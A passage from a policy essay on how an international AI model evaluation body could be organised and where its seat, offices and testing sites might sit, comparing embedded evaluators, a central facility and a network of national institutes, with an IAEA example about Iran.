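The weak point of a network of national institutes is that each, whether American or Chinese, would be judging its own country's companies. The IAEA and the OPCW use national laboratories too, but they can send a sample to a laboratory in another country. An AI network could borrow the OPCW's rule and require a second institute to repeat the most important tests. It could also check the institutes' competence by giving them all a model with known hidden flaws and seeing which institutes find the flaws. Both safeguards would require governments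 to let foreign institutes test their companies' models.

This design requires the least from a seat. The secretariat would need meeting rooms, a secure way to exchange reports, and enough experts to write the common methods and check the institutes' work.

| Design | Where the testing happens | What should be at the seat | What can be elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Inside the companies | Appointments, supervision and comparison of findings | Evaluators, their local offices and the model files |
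| Central facility | On the body's own computers | Approval of tests and final judgements | Computers, engineers and stored models |
| National network | At national institutes | Common methods, checks on institutes and emergency meetings | Nearly all testing and most specialists |

### Spreading the body over several cities

The body could also combine these designs, with its governing board and secretariat in Vienna or Geneva, evaluators' offices in San Francisco and Beijing, and a computing site in another country. Governments that lost the bid for the headquarters could then host one of the other sites, as happened with the renewable energy agency.

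Each extra site would need its own legal protection, security and managers. Governments might also give offices to countries that lost the bid for the headquarters, with little thought for where the specialists are. A government hosting an office in Beijing or San Francisco could still obstruct its work, but it would do less damage than if it hosted the headquarters. The director-general and the board would be in another country, where they could report the obstruction, and the other offices could keep working.

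### What still gathers at headquarters

The best argument that the seat still matters is that inspectors' findings have no consequences until governments act on them. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement. The agency's Statute required the Board to report this to the Security Council, but the Board waited more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States. The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026. The delay would have been the same if the inspectors had worked from Tokyo or Toronto, because the decision belonged to the governments on the Board in Vienna.

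An AI body would face similar choices. An evaluator in San Francisco might quickly find a dangerous capability, but the director-general and the board would have to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, whom to warn and what to ask of the company. Governments with diplomats at the seat could question the evidence and look for allies before the board met, and the host government would still have easy access to the officials and diplomats there.

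Ambitious evaluators would also want to spend time at the seat, because the managers who decide promotions would probably work there. Specialists who refused to leave California might never get senior posts, and the body could end up with leaders who knew the diplomats well but had not tested a model for years. It could reduce that risk by requiring its senior technical managers to have worked recently as evaluators, and by letting some of them work from the offices near the developers.
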